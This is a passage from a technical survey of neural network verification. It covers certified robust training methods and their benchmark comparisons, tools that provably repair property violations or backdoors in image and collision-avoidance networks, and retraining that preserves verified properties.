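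A single neuron can produce such a jump. Let its pre-activation be a = x + b, with x between −1 and 1. DeepPoly bounds the neuron's output from below by the line 0 if the negative part of the pre-activation's range is longer, and by the line a if the positive part is longer. If b = −0.01, the range is [−1.01, 0.99], and the lower limit on the output is 0. If b = 0.01, the range is [−0.99, 1.01], and the limit drops to −0.99. Changing b by 0.02 therefore moves the limit by 0.99, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval analysis gives a lower limit of 0 in both cases.

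Training with bounds also changes the network they apply to. Interval bounds are loose for an ordinary network, but training on them moves the weights toward values that make the intervals nearly exact, as in the network with c = 0. Mao and colleagues measure this with *propagation tightness*, roughly the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds. A value near 1 means the intervals are almost exact, but also that training has restricted the weights heavily. At small perturbation sizes, the networks with the best certified accuracy had tightness close to zero, so heavy restriction was unnecessary. At larger sizes there was no clear pattern, and loosening the restriction carelessly could reduce certified accuracy.

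The advantage of intervals also depends on the perturbation size. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final output. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, it had lower certified accuracy than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but higher at 2/255. (Pixel values have 256 levels, so 2/255 allows each colour value to change by two levels.)

### Mixing the certified and adversarial losses

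If intervals overestimate the worst loss and attacks underestimate it, a mixture of the two may come closer than either. The most successful recent methods train on such a mixture. Their training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the final result is still sound because a verifier has to prove each case afterwards.

*SABR*, by Müller and colleagues (2023), first uses PGD to find a bad input and then computes intervals only for a small box around it. Suppose the attack on the running example gives a box with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both pre-activations are at most 1.1, so y is at most 2.2w. A penalty based on this bound allows w up to about 0.68, much closer to the true limit of 0.75 than the 0.375 from full intervals. The small box contains a worst input in this example, but in general it may not.

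*MTL-IBP*, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

With α = 0.1, the losses of 1.31 and 0.31 from the earlier example give a combined loss of 0.41. Setting α to 1 gives plain IBP, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training.

*TAPS* instead splits the network in two. It uses interval bounds for the first layers and an adversarial attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

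### How the methods compare

Researchers had often compared new methods with published figures for older ones, although the verifiers, training schedules and tuning effort differed. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned them all systematically. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods by a single pair of figures each may favour one of them. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used 300 automated trials per method and benchmark to find each method's *Pareto front*, the settings for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

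The table shows results on CIFAR-10 as standard accuracy / certified accuracy, in per cent. For 2026 it gives one setting from each front.

| Method | 2/255, 2024 | 2/255, 2026 | 8/255, 2024 | 8/255, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 / about 0 | – | 78.7 / about 0 | – |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
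| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches a standard accuracy of 91.3%, so even the best certified network at 2/255 scores about 11 points lower.

Adversarially trained networks can be hard to fool even though their verified scores are zero. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of the test images, more than any of the certified networks, but the verifier failed to prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At 8/255, however, certified training matched PGD training even against attacks. SABR's network withstood them on 36.1% of images and the PGD-trained one on 35.9%, although a newer adversarial method reached 42.5%.

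At 2/255, the mixed methods clearly beat plain IBP. At 8/255, standard accuracy has improved since 2018, but certified accuracy has hardly moved, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this size has stalled. They also found that CROWN-IBP had been poorly tuned. It did best at 2/255 when it kept more weight on the linear bounds to the end of training, while at 8/255 it had to switch almost entirely to interval bounds. Looser bounds therefore seem to help mainly when the neighbourhood is large.

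No method was best everywhere. At the smaller perturbation sizes, SABR usually gave the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the strongest guarantees.

All these figures are somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255.

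### Networks that are still hard to verify

Certified training makes proofs easier, but the best networks still strain complete verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
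|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. These alone used about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

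A timeout counts against certified accuracy even if the network is robust at that image. The normal network at 2/255 could therefore be robust on up to 72.6% of the images and the wide one on up to 74.6%. We can't tell which of the two is more robust, even though the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower in the table.

The competition benchmark contains ten tasks for each network, including three that had timed out, to encourage faster verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend training networks to be quick to verify, rather than using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a limit of 100 seconds produced the same Pareto fronts as a limit of 1,000. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

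### Training for stable neurons

Complete verifiers spend most of their time splitting on unstable neurons, so training networks to have fewer of these neurons can speed them up. Duong and colleagues trace this approach to Xiao and colleagues, who in 2019 added stability to the training objective. A neuron whose pre-activation lies in [l, u] is unstable exactly when l × u is negative, so training can penalise negative products. In the running example, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the product for each is −4.

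Adding 2 to both pre-activations would shift their range to [0, 4], making the neurons stable. Subtracting 4 from the output would then give y = 2x₁, and a single linear calculation could find its exact maximum. But this network can only compute a linear function. A useful stability penalty has to leave enough unstable neurons for the network to perform its task.

Certified training reduces instability even without a special penalty. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by feeding each network 50 noisy versions of an image and counting the neurons that were on for some versions and off for others. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a leading adversarial method. Many of the stable neurons are permanently off, which could waste capacity, but at this perturbation size TAPS and MTL-IBP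 switched off even more neurons than plain IBP and were still more accurate.

Similar penalties can help when a network replaces a slower model within a larger optimisation problem. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds terms based on interval bounds to the training loss, because loose bounds on the neurons weaken the relaxation that the optimiser uses.

Other researchers find neurons that are stable, or nearly so, and replace their ReLUs with linear functions. Duong and colleagues object that the verifier then proves something about the modified network, not the original. Their own verifier, VeriStable, avoids this by leaving the network unchanged. The objection doesn't apply if the user deploys the modified network.

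The tool ReluSplitter works in the opposite direction and makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It replaces stable neurons with unstable ones. For example, if a neuron always outputs its pre-activation a, two ReLUs can do the same job:

a = c + ReLU(a − c) − ReLU(c − a).

If c lies inside the range of a, both new neurons are unstable. The 2026 competition used such networks, made from older benchmarks including ACAS Xu, and allowed three times as long for each modified task.

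## Can a violation be removed by editing weights instead of retraining?

Retraining adjusts the weights in many small steps, and only a later run of the verifier can show whether the property now holds. *Provable repair* instead makes the property a condition of the search. It treats some of the network's weights θ as unknowns and gives a solver this problem:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to: for every x that meets the precondition, f(x) with weights θ′ meets the postcondition.

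Every solution is a network that satisfies the property, and the best one changes the weights as little as possible. A complete solver can also report when no solution exists, which gradient descent cannot do.

### One step on the running network

For the earlier false claim y ≤ 1.5, suppose the solver can change only the two output weights in y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The hidden layer stays the same, so the square still divides into the same four triangles, one for each on-off pattern of the hidden neurons. All four have a corner at (0, 0), where y = 0. The output is linear inside each triangle, so it is largest at a corner.

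| Hidden neurons | Other two corners | Output there |
|---|---|---|
| both on | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2w₁ and 2w₂ |
| only h₁ on | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 2w₁ and 0 |
| only h₂ on | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 2w₂ and 0 |
| both off | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 and 0 |

The infinitely many constraints, one for each input, reduce to 2w₁ ≤ 1.5 and 2w₂ ≤ 1.5. The weights closest to (1, 1) that satisfy both are (0.75, 0.75), and the solver finds them in one step. The retraining loop needed two rounds and made a larger change.

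Even the smallest change causes some drawdown, because it lowers the output by a quarter everywhere. The solver minimises the change in the weights, not the change in the network's behaviour.

Many tools repair the network only on a list of counterexamples. If the list contains just (1, 0), the result depends on how the solver measures the change. Minimising the straight-line distance gives (0.75, 0.75) again, but minimising the sum of the absolute changes may equally well give (0.5, 1), which still violates the property.

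### One layer at a time

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks Using Verification* (Goldberger et al., 2020) uses a verifier to repair a network. The inputs are fixed and the weights of one layer are unknown, the reverse of ordinary verification. The verifier searches for a weight change of at most a given size that corrects the network's outputs on the listed inputs, and repeated queries narrow down the smallest size that works. The guarantee covers only those inputs. If ReLUs follow the edited layer, the verifier may have to split on them, so a query can take exponential time.

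Earlier layers are harder to edit because new weights can also turn neurons on or off. Suppose the first hidden neuron becomes ReLU(x₁ + qx₂), with q unknown. At the input (−0.5, 1), its value is q − 0.5 if q is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, a condition that a linear program cannot express.

Sotoudeh and Thakur remove the "if" in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Their tool, PRDNN, runs two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the old weights and decides which neurons are on. The value copy uses the new weights to calculate the numbers, but each of its neurons is on exactly when the matching neuron in the activation copy is on. The first hidden neuron then becomes

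h₁ = x₁ + qx₂ if x₁ + x₂ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

For any given input, the old weights determine whether the condition holds, so the output is linear in q. The output is also linear in all the weights of any one layer, but not in the weights of two layers together, because their unknowns would multiply each other. The smallest repair of a layer is therefore the solution of a linear program. To repair a whole region, PRDNN adds a constraint at every corner of every linear piece of the network, as in the table above. The repair doesn't move the pieces because the old weights define their borders.

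This method requires the user to deploy both copies, and Liang and colleagues describe turning them back into one ordinary network as largely an open problem. Repairs of the output layer are an exception, since they affect no later neuron. The repaired function can also have jumps. With q = 0.5, the value of h₁ jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the input crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 at (1, −1).

The number of corners is a more serious limit. A box of MNIST images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so for images PRDNN can only repair individual points. In tests by Liang and colleagues on N₂,₉, a collision-avoidance network with only five inputs, PRDNN repaired the output layer in 20.5 seconds but hung on the other five layers. Its successor APRNN, published in 2023, preserves the original architecture, so the result is an ordinary network. But APRNN also relies on corners, so it has the same difficulty with high-dimensional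 regions.

### Editing with linear bounds

Tao and Thakur avoid enumerating the linear pieces in their 2024 work on *parametric linear relaxation*. They compute linear bounds on the output but leave the weights in these bounds as unknowns. In the running network, the upper lines of the two ReLUs give, for non-negative weights,

y ≤ w₁((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) + w₂((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1).

The largest value of the right-hand side on the square is either 2w₁ + w₂, at (1, 1), or w₁ + 2w₂, at (1, −1). The smallest change that keeps both at or below 1.5 sets the weights to (0.5, 0.5). In a box with many dimensions, a linear program can handle the maximum one coordinate at a time instead of listing every corner.

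The bound is sound, so the guarantee covers every input in the region, but using the bound makes the edit larger. Each weight falls by 0.5, twice as much as necessary, as it did in certified training with linear bounds. The experimental comparisons of repair tools below do not include this method.

### Patches that leave the old weights alone

A repair can also add a correction to the network's output in the places where it is wrong. REASSURE, which Fu and Li introduced in 2022, does this for one linear piece of the network at a time. Where both hidden neurons are on, the running network computes y = 2x₁. Adding p(x) = −x₁/2 lowers this to 1.5x₁, which is never above 1.5. To keep the correction inside this triangle, the method uses a function g that equals 1 in the triangle and falls to 0 in a narrow strip around it. The patch is

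ReLU(p + K(g − 1)) − ReLU(−p + K(g − 1)).

Inside the triangle, g = 1 and the patch equals p. Beyond the strip, g = 0, and both ReLUs give 0 if K is at least the maximum of |p|. The guarantee covers all inputs in the patched piece. But three of the four triangles contain violations of y ≤ 1.5, so even this network needs three patches, and a neighbourhood of an image can contain an enormous number of pieces.

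*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns a patch to a whole input region. Its tool, PatchPro, stores the images x₁, x₂, … whose neighbourhoods need repair and trains a small extra network Pᵢ for each. If a new input x lies within radius r of xᵢ, the system outputs N(x) + Pᵢ(x), where N is the original network.

PatchPro trains each patch by gradient descent on a certified loss computed from DeepPoly bounds. If training stalls, PatchPro bisects the region, as ART does. A loss of zero proves that the patched system is robust throughout the neighbourhood.

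Each neighbourhood needs its own patch, so the repaired network grows with the number of neighbourhoods. On MNIST, a patch is a single linear layer with 7,840 weights, and repairing 1,000 neighbourhoods adds almost 8 million. Training the patches took 12 to 21 minutes.

For larger image classifiers, computing DeepPoly bounds through the whole network would be too slow, and the bounds would be too loose. PatchPro therefore attaches the patches near the output and estimates each neuron's range there from images found by attacks. These ranges may be too narrow, so the repairs are not guaranteed. The paper's abstract claims provable repair on several high-dimensional data sets, but among the image sets tested, the paper proves repairs only for MNIST.

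### Finding the neurons responsible

Other tools search for better weights directly, without the guarantee. Searching millions of weights would be impractical, so they first select a few neurons or weights that seem responsible for the fault.

CARE, from 2022, selects neurons by their estimated causal effect on the violation and adjusts their weights using *particle swarm optimisation*. This method, which needs no gradients, starts with a group of candidate weight settings and repeatedly moves each one towards both its own best setting so far and the group's best so far.

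Liang and colleagues use the same search in the second version of BIRDNN, but choose the neurons by a simpler method. They compare each neuron's values on inputs that violate the property with its values on inputs that satisfy it, and select the ten neurons with the largest differences. On three collision-avoidance networks, this selection took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 36 to 41 seconds for CARE. The whole repair took about 17 seconds, compared with 198 to 370 seconds for CARE. When they restricted the repair to a single layer, adjusting five neurons was enough whichever layer they used, but adjusting only one or three sometimes failed.

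Arachne selects weights that strongly affect the wrong answers but have little effect on the right ones, then searches for new values for them by differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining old ones. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arachne scales poorly and fixes only narrow kinds of error. Their tool changes neurons' values while the network runs, without changing its weights. They report that changes to one layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average.

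NNrepair is closer to provable repair, although Liang and colleagues do not class it as provable. It uses activation patterns to identify suspicious neurons, then solves constraints on their weights. Gopinath and colleagues extract similar patterns and list repair as one application of their method.

The most recent of these tools is SHARPEN, presented in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It selects neurons by their approximate *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that here divides credit for the network's output fairly among its neurons. SHARPEN ranks the layers first and then the neurons in the most suspicious layers. It searches for new weights by drawing random candidates, scoring them, and shifting the distribution towards the best ones, while learning which weights should change together.

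The effect of an edit depends heavily on which neurons are adjusted. In a test on a backdoored image classifier, adjusting the top-ranked neurons reduced the backdoor's success rate by 99%. Adjusting the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.5%, and adjusting the lowest-ranked ones reduced it by 0.05%.

But for backdoors, SHARPEN's ranking requires comparing the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack. A user who has the clean version could deploy it instead of repairing the faulty one.

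### Measuring a repair

Four measures are common in this literature:

- the share of the given violations that the repair removes
- *transfer*, the share of violations that the repair tool has not seen but that disappear too
- drawdown
- time

Chi and colleagues tested five tools on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. They gave 500 counterexamples to each tool that needed examples and measured transfer on another 5,000. Drawdown here means the share of test inputs for which the network's advice changed. The table gives averages over the 35 networks.

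| Tool | Given violations removed | Unseen violations removed | Advice changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20 s |
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 541 s |
| ART (retraining) | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 17 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21 s |

PRDNN was the fastest but changed most of the network's advice. A small change to a weight that every input uses can alter many decisions. The figure for REASSURE is odd because its patches should not affect other inputs. PatchPro changed nothing in the test, as expected of a patch that is active only where the property applies. Among the tools that modify the original weights, the retraining method ART did best overall. SpecRepair's published drawdown was even lower, but it was measured on different test inputs.

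Comparing drawdown figures from different papers can be misleading. For PRDNN on the networks N₃,₃ and N₂,₉, Liang and colleagues report an average drawdown of only 0.01%, while Chi and colleagues report 66.4% and 94.9%. The main reason is probably that they define drawdown differently. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of previously acceptable answers that break the property after the repair. If a network's advice changes from weak left to strong right without breaking the property, only Chi and colleagues count the change as drawdown. The two studies also required N₂,₉ to satisfy different properties, property 8 in one and property 2 in the other.

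PatchPro's developers also attacked image classifiers and used each tool to repair the violations they found. The next table shows the results for a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 100 images and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. "Unseen violations" are other images from the same 100 neighbourhoods that fooled the original network. For "withstands a new attack", they attacked the repaired network itself and counted the neighbourhoods in which they found no violation.

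| Tool | Given violations removed | Unseen violations removed | Withstands a new attack | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0% | 22.2% | 1% | 1.3 | 5 s |
| PRDNN | 100% | 69.1% | 0% | 1.0 | 10 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.0% | 0% | 0.1 | 105 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 14.7% | 0% | 0.0 | 897 s |
| TRADES (retraining) | 94% | 88.0% | 57% | 0.7 | 10 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 30 s |

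TRADES, a form of adversarial training, missed six of the given images but protected far more neighbourhoods than the point repairs did. ART had succeeded on the collision-avoidance networks, but here it reduced accuracy by 88.7 points, to about the level of random guessing.

The results depend strongly on the network. On a larger fully connected MNIST network with the same settings, APRNN lost 25.8 points of accuracy, and TRADES corrected only 27% of the given images. On VGG19, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 images and changes of up to 4/255, APRNN lost 46.4 points and TRADES lost 6.1. On ResNet18, however, APRNN lost less than TRADES, 6.1 points compared with 10.1.

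The comparison also puts retraining at a disadvantage. TRADES's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of given images, which suggests that it trained on those images alone. Users who still have the full training set could probably do much better, as the adversarially trained networks did in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues report much better results for repair without a guarantee. SHARPEN reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks by 95.0% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and by 99.8% on a traffic-sign classifier, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on both. CARE reduced it by 90.1% and 96.2%, although in the tests by Chi and colleagues it had corrected at most 11% of the given CIFAR-10 images. APRNN reduced it by 68.6% and 96.7%, but accuracy on traffic signs fell by 34%. PIAT, an adversarial training method, reduced the success rate by 82.4% and 73.5%.

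These tests were easier because Sun and colleagues used a simple one-step attack and counted it as successful only if the network chose one particular class, such as "airplane". If the repaired network misclassifies the image as a frog, the attack counts as a failure even though the answer is still wrong. A repair can therefore score well just by making the network less likely to answer "airplane".

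SHARPEN was also the fastest tool in the backdoor tests, averaging 80 seconds, compared with 650 for APRNN and 13,655 for CARE. CARE spent nearly all of its time on one large network, where it barely weakened the backdoor. SHARPEN's results varied between repairs, and one repair on that network reduced accuracy by 11.3%.

In both papers, the researchers ran the competing tools themselves. Some of the differences may therefore come from how well they tuned each tool.

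### Do repairs merely memorise?

A tool that corrects 100 listed inputs may have done little more than memorize 100 answers. For images, the MNIST results support this concern. REASSURE corrected every given image but only 14.7% of the unseen violations in the neighbourhoods around them. PRDNN corrected 69.1% of the unseen violations, or 90.3% when given 1,000 images. A new attack still succeeded in every neighbourhood, because correcting the old network's mistakes does not prevent the repaired network from making others nearby.

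Point repairs transferred much better on the collision-avoidance networks. Repairing 500 counterexamples removed 97.3% of the unseen violations with PRDNN and 92.2% with REASSURE. These networks have only five inputs, so 500 points sample the region where the property fails fairly well, whereas a similar number could not cover a 784-dimensional neighbourhood.

A guarantee for a whole region answers part of the objection, because it covers inputs that nobody listed. But PatchPro's guarantee on MNIST still amounts to one stored answer per neighbourhood. The system already checks whether an input is close to a stored image, so it could return that image's label without running any network. When Chi and colleagues trained one patch for all the neighbourhoods of a CIFAR-10 classifier, it corrected only 8% to 18% of the given images. The separate patches evidently don't share a correction that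 would also apply to new images.

The same researchers report that the repair transfers well to new images. On the MNIST network in the table, the repaired system withstood attacks on 98.2% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 48.5% for TRADES. For an image outside the stored neighbourhoods, PatchPro activates all the patches for the class that the original network predicts. In the evaluation, however, PatchPro chose the patches using the clean image and kept them when the attacker changed it. In practice, it would have only the altered image, and if the original network misclassified that image, PatchPro would activate the patches for the wrong class. The researchers suggest detecting such images with a separate method, but the 98.2% does not account for that detector's errors.

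Memorisation is less of a concern when the violations have a common cause. All the inputs that activate a backdoor share a trigger, so a correction based on some of them can work for the rest. SHARPEN used 1,000 test images to repair each backdoored network and the rest to check the result. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the backdoor's success rate on the images used for checking fell by an average of 98.7% over three kinds of trigger, while accuracy fell by about 1%.

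## How can a verified network be retrained without losing its proof?

A proof about a network depends on its exact weights, so changing any of them voids the proof, even if the property still holds. In the running example, the claim y ≤ 2 is true for the output weights (1, 1). It is still true for (1, 0.9), but it needs a new proof. For (1, 1.25) it is false, because the input (1, −1) gives y = 2.5.

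Users often retrain networks to keep up with new data or to add a task. A network retrained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, and the lost behaviour can include a verified property. *Continual learning* methods are designed to prevent this, but they mostly protect accuracy on earlier tasks and don't guarantee that verified properties will still hold. Training on all the old data again would help, but users may not have it, for instance if they got the network from another company.

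Users can constrain the retraining so that the old proof, or a slightly altered one, still applies. Or they can verify the retrained network again, reusing parts of the old proof to save time.

### Certified continual learning

Pham and Sun developed the first approach under the name *certified continual learning*. It starts from a verified network with one certificate for each property, which stores an interval for every neuron. The procedure is:

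1. Draw a few random inputs from each certificate's precondition, label them with the old network's answers, and add them to the new training data.
2. Train on this data, with a penalty for neurons that leave their stored intervals.
3. Check each certificate layer by layer. If a check fails, run the verifier again. If it proves the property, store the new certificate.
4. If the verifier fails too, change the neurons' biases (the constants added to their weighted sums) so that the neurons return to their intervals. Pham and Sun call this *clipping*.
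5. If no bias fits, widen the intervals as far as the property allows, and clip again.

The first step used five samples for each collision-avoidance network and ten per certificate for the other networks. Pham and Sun kept these numbers small because the samples don't follow the distribution of real data and could distort the network's behaviour elsewhere.

The penalty in the second step applies only to training inputs that meet a certificate's precondition. For each neuron with value v and stored interval [l, u], it is

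0 if v lies in [l, u], and (v − (l + u)/2)² otherwise.

If the interval is [0, 4], a value of 3.9 adds no penalty and a value of 4.1 adds a penalty of (4.1 − 2)² = 4.41. The penalty depends on the samples from the first step, since the new data may contain no inputs that meet the precondition. According to Pham and Sun, even the original training data rarely contains such inputs. The penalty tests only individual inputs, so it provides no guarantee by itself.

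The method can also add neurons for a new task. They receive values from the old neurons but send none back, so they can't change the old neurons' intervals. A further penalty discourages changes to the old weights. New outputs still require a new proof. For example, a certificate for a network that distinguishes 0 from 1 may prove that the score for 1 is higher than the score for 0, but it doesn't limit the scores for 2 and 3 that the larger network also computes.

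*InTAct* (2025) uses a similar idea to reduce forgetting in general. It finds the range of each neuron's activations during earlier tasks, then limits how later updates can change the network within those ranges, but not outside them.

### When a new bias is enough

Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum plus a bias b. The checker knows the new weights and the stored intervals of the previous layer, so it can calculate that the weighted sum lies between m and M. The certificate requires the neuron's value to lie in [l, u]. The bias therefore has to satisfy m + b ≥ l and M + b ≤ u, or

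l − m ≤ b ≤ u − M.

Such a bias exists only if M − m ≤ u − l, meaning that the range of the weighted sum is no wider than the neuron's interval. If several biases are permitted, the algorithm takes their midpoint.

In the running example, the certificate for y ≤ 4 bounds h₁ and h₂ within [0, 2] and y within [0, 4]. Suppose retraining changes the output to y = 0.9h₁ + 0.8h₂ + 0.8. The weighted sum lies in [0, 3.4], so the computed range for y is [0.8, 4.2], and the check fails because the upper bound exceeds 4. Any bias from 0 to 0.6 would pass, since it keeps y within [0, 4]. Choosing the midpoint, 0.3, gives a range of [0.3, 3.7].

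If retraining instead produces the weights 1.2 and 1.1, the weighted sum lies in [0, 4.6], which is too wide for any bias to shift into [0, 4]. But the property only limits y from above. The lower limit of 0 is a by-product of the old proof, so we can lower it to −0.6. A bias of −0.6 then keeps y in [−0.6, 4].

To find out which limits can move, Pham and Sun use a solver, MathSAT, to compute a Craig interpolant between the certificate's last constraint and the property. The tool may then widen any interval as long as the interpolant remains true. In practice it moves an upper limit u to u + K|u| and a lower limit l to l − K|l|, with K = 1 by default. (This rule can't move a limit that is exactly 0, as in the example above.)

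Pham and Sun clip only the output layer to avoid losing accuracy, though in principle the tool could widen and clip every layer, working back from the output. The result is a proof only if the intervals for the last hidden layer are correct for the retrained network. Retraining changes the earlier layers as well, so the tool also has to confirm those intervals.

When there are several certificates, one bias has to satisfy all of them. The algorithm adds the certificates one at a time, and if it can't satisfy a new one along with those it has already accepted, it drops the new one. The remaining certificates are valid, but which ones remain may depend on the order in which they were added.

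### A worked repair

The method needed clipping to restore property 3 for one collision-avoidance network. This version chooses the advisory with the highest score, and the old certificate relied on the score for weak right (output 2) always being higher than the score for clear of conflict (output 0).

After retraining, the weighted sum for output 0 lay in [−3.2225, 2.8899], and its stored interval was [−3.3497, 1.7532]. The bias had to be at least −3.3497 + 3.2225 = −0.1272 to respect the lower limit and at most 1.7532 − 2.8899 = −1.1367 to respect the upper limit. No bias satisfies both conditions, and the other four outputs had the same problem.

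The solver found the interpolant

output 2 ≥ output 0 + 0.2880.

This remains true if output 0 gets lower or output 2 gets higher. The tool could therefore double the distance from zero of output 0's lower limit and of output 2's upper limit:

| | Output 0, clear of conflict | Output 2, weak right |
|---|---|---|
| Stored interval | [−3.3497, 1.7532] | [2.0411, 2.3862] |
| Weighted sum after retraining | [−3.2225, 2.8899] | [0.7049, 2.4317] |
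| Widened interval | [−6.6994, 1.7532] | [2.0411, 4.7724] |
| Biases that fit | −3.4769 to −1.1367 | 1.3362 to 2.3407 |

With biases from these ranges, output 0 (clear of conflict) never exceeds 1.7532 and output 2 never falls below 2.0411. Clear of conflict therefore can't have the highest score, whatever the other three scores are.

The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. The new biases affect the advice for every input, including those far outside the precondition of property 3. When Pham and Sun tried larger values of K, accuracy fell steeply until K reached about 3. Choosing the midpoint may be partly responsible. For output 0, the midpoint is about −2.3 with K = 1 and about −4.0 with K = 2, although a bias of −1.1367 is low enough in both cases. Pham and Sun describe the ideal repair as the one that changes the parameters least, and taking the nearest permitted bias would come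 closer to that.

A single property of this kind is easy to restore, because adding a large enough constant to the weak-right score always raises it above the clear-of-conflict score. Several properties can conflict, as when the score for 0 must be higher than the score for 1 around an image of a 0 but lower around an image of a 1. If retraining has made the ranges too wide, no pair of biases satisfies both properties.

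### Which steps kept the properties?

Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network:

- 42 ACAS Xu networks that satisfy property 3. They retrained these on inputs from the precondition of property 10, whose postcondition is the opposite of property 3's.
- An MNIST classifier for the digits 0 to 4, proved robust around 25 images. They retrained it on the digits 5 to 9.
- A CIFAR-10 classifier for five classes, also proved robust around 25 images. They retrained it on the other five classes.
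- A network that predicts income from census data, proved fair for ten people. They retrained it on examples of discrimination that a testing tool had generated.

The table gives the number of properties kept, followed by the accuracy after retraining.

| Method | ACAS Xu (42) | MNIST (25) | CIFAR-10 (25) | Census (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 37, 89.3% | 0, 46.9% | 0, 37.0% | 10, 81.9% |
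| With samples from the preconditions | 41, 89.5% | 25, 75.3% | 25, 29.6% | 10, 83.5% |
| With 20% of the old data | 42, 90.8% | 23, 93.0% | 4, 46.8% | 10, 84.1% |
| Full method | 42, 89.4% | 25, 74.7% | 25, 33.0% | 10, 82.6% |
| Full method with 20% of the old data | 42, 90.7% | 25, 93.2% | 25, 39.8% | 10, 84.1% |

The full method kept all 102 properties, and the samples alone kept 101, so the penalty, clipping and interpolation together saved at most one more property. The census network kept its properties under every method, so its results don't show whether any of the methods helps.

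The experiments don't show how useful clipping would be on harder tasks, where samples might fail more often. Pham and Sun expect that the tool would need to clip much more often without the samples, but they didn't run the full method without them.

The robustness properties were also undemanding. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring 8-bit brightness levels differ by about 0.004, so the only 8-bit image in each CIFAR-10 neighbourhood is the original. Preserving such a property is close to preserving the label of one image, which may be why ten samples per neighbourhood were enough.

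Some of the properties counted as lost may still have been true, because Pham and Sun checked them with DeepPoly, which is incomplete.

Keeping the guarantees can reduce accuracy. With 20% of the old data, the full method kept all 25 CIFAR-10 properties and ordinary retraining kept four, but the full method's accuracy was seven points lower. On MNIST, accuracy was almost the same. The added training time was small. On CIFAR-10, the full method took 7 minutes 57 seconds and ordinary retraining took 7 minutes 26 seconds.

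### Four rounds of retraining

A network in use may need retraining many times. Pham and Sun trained an MNIST network on the digits 0 and 1, proved it robust around 25 images of these digits, and then added two new digits in each of four more rounds. The table shows accuracy on all the digits seen so far.

| Digits learned | Ordinary retraining | Full method | Full method with 20% of the old data |
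|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| 6 | 30.9% | 60.1% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 44.8% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 34.2% | 89.5% |

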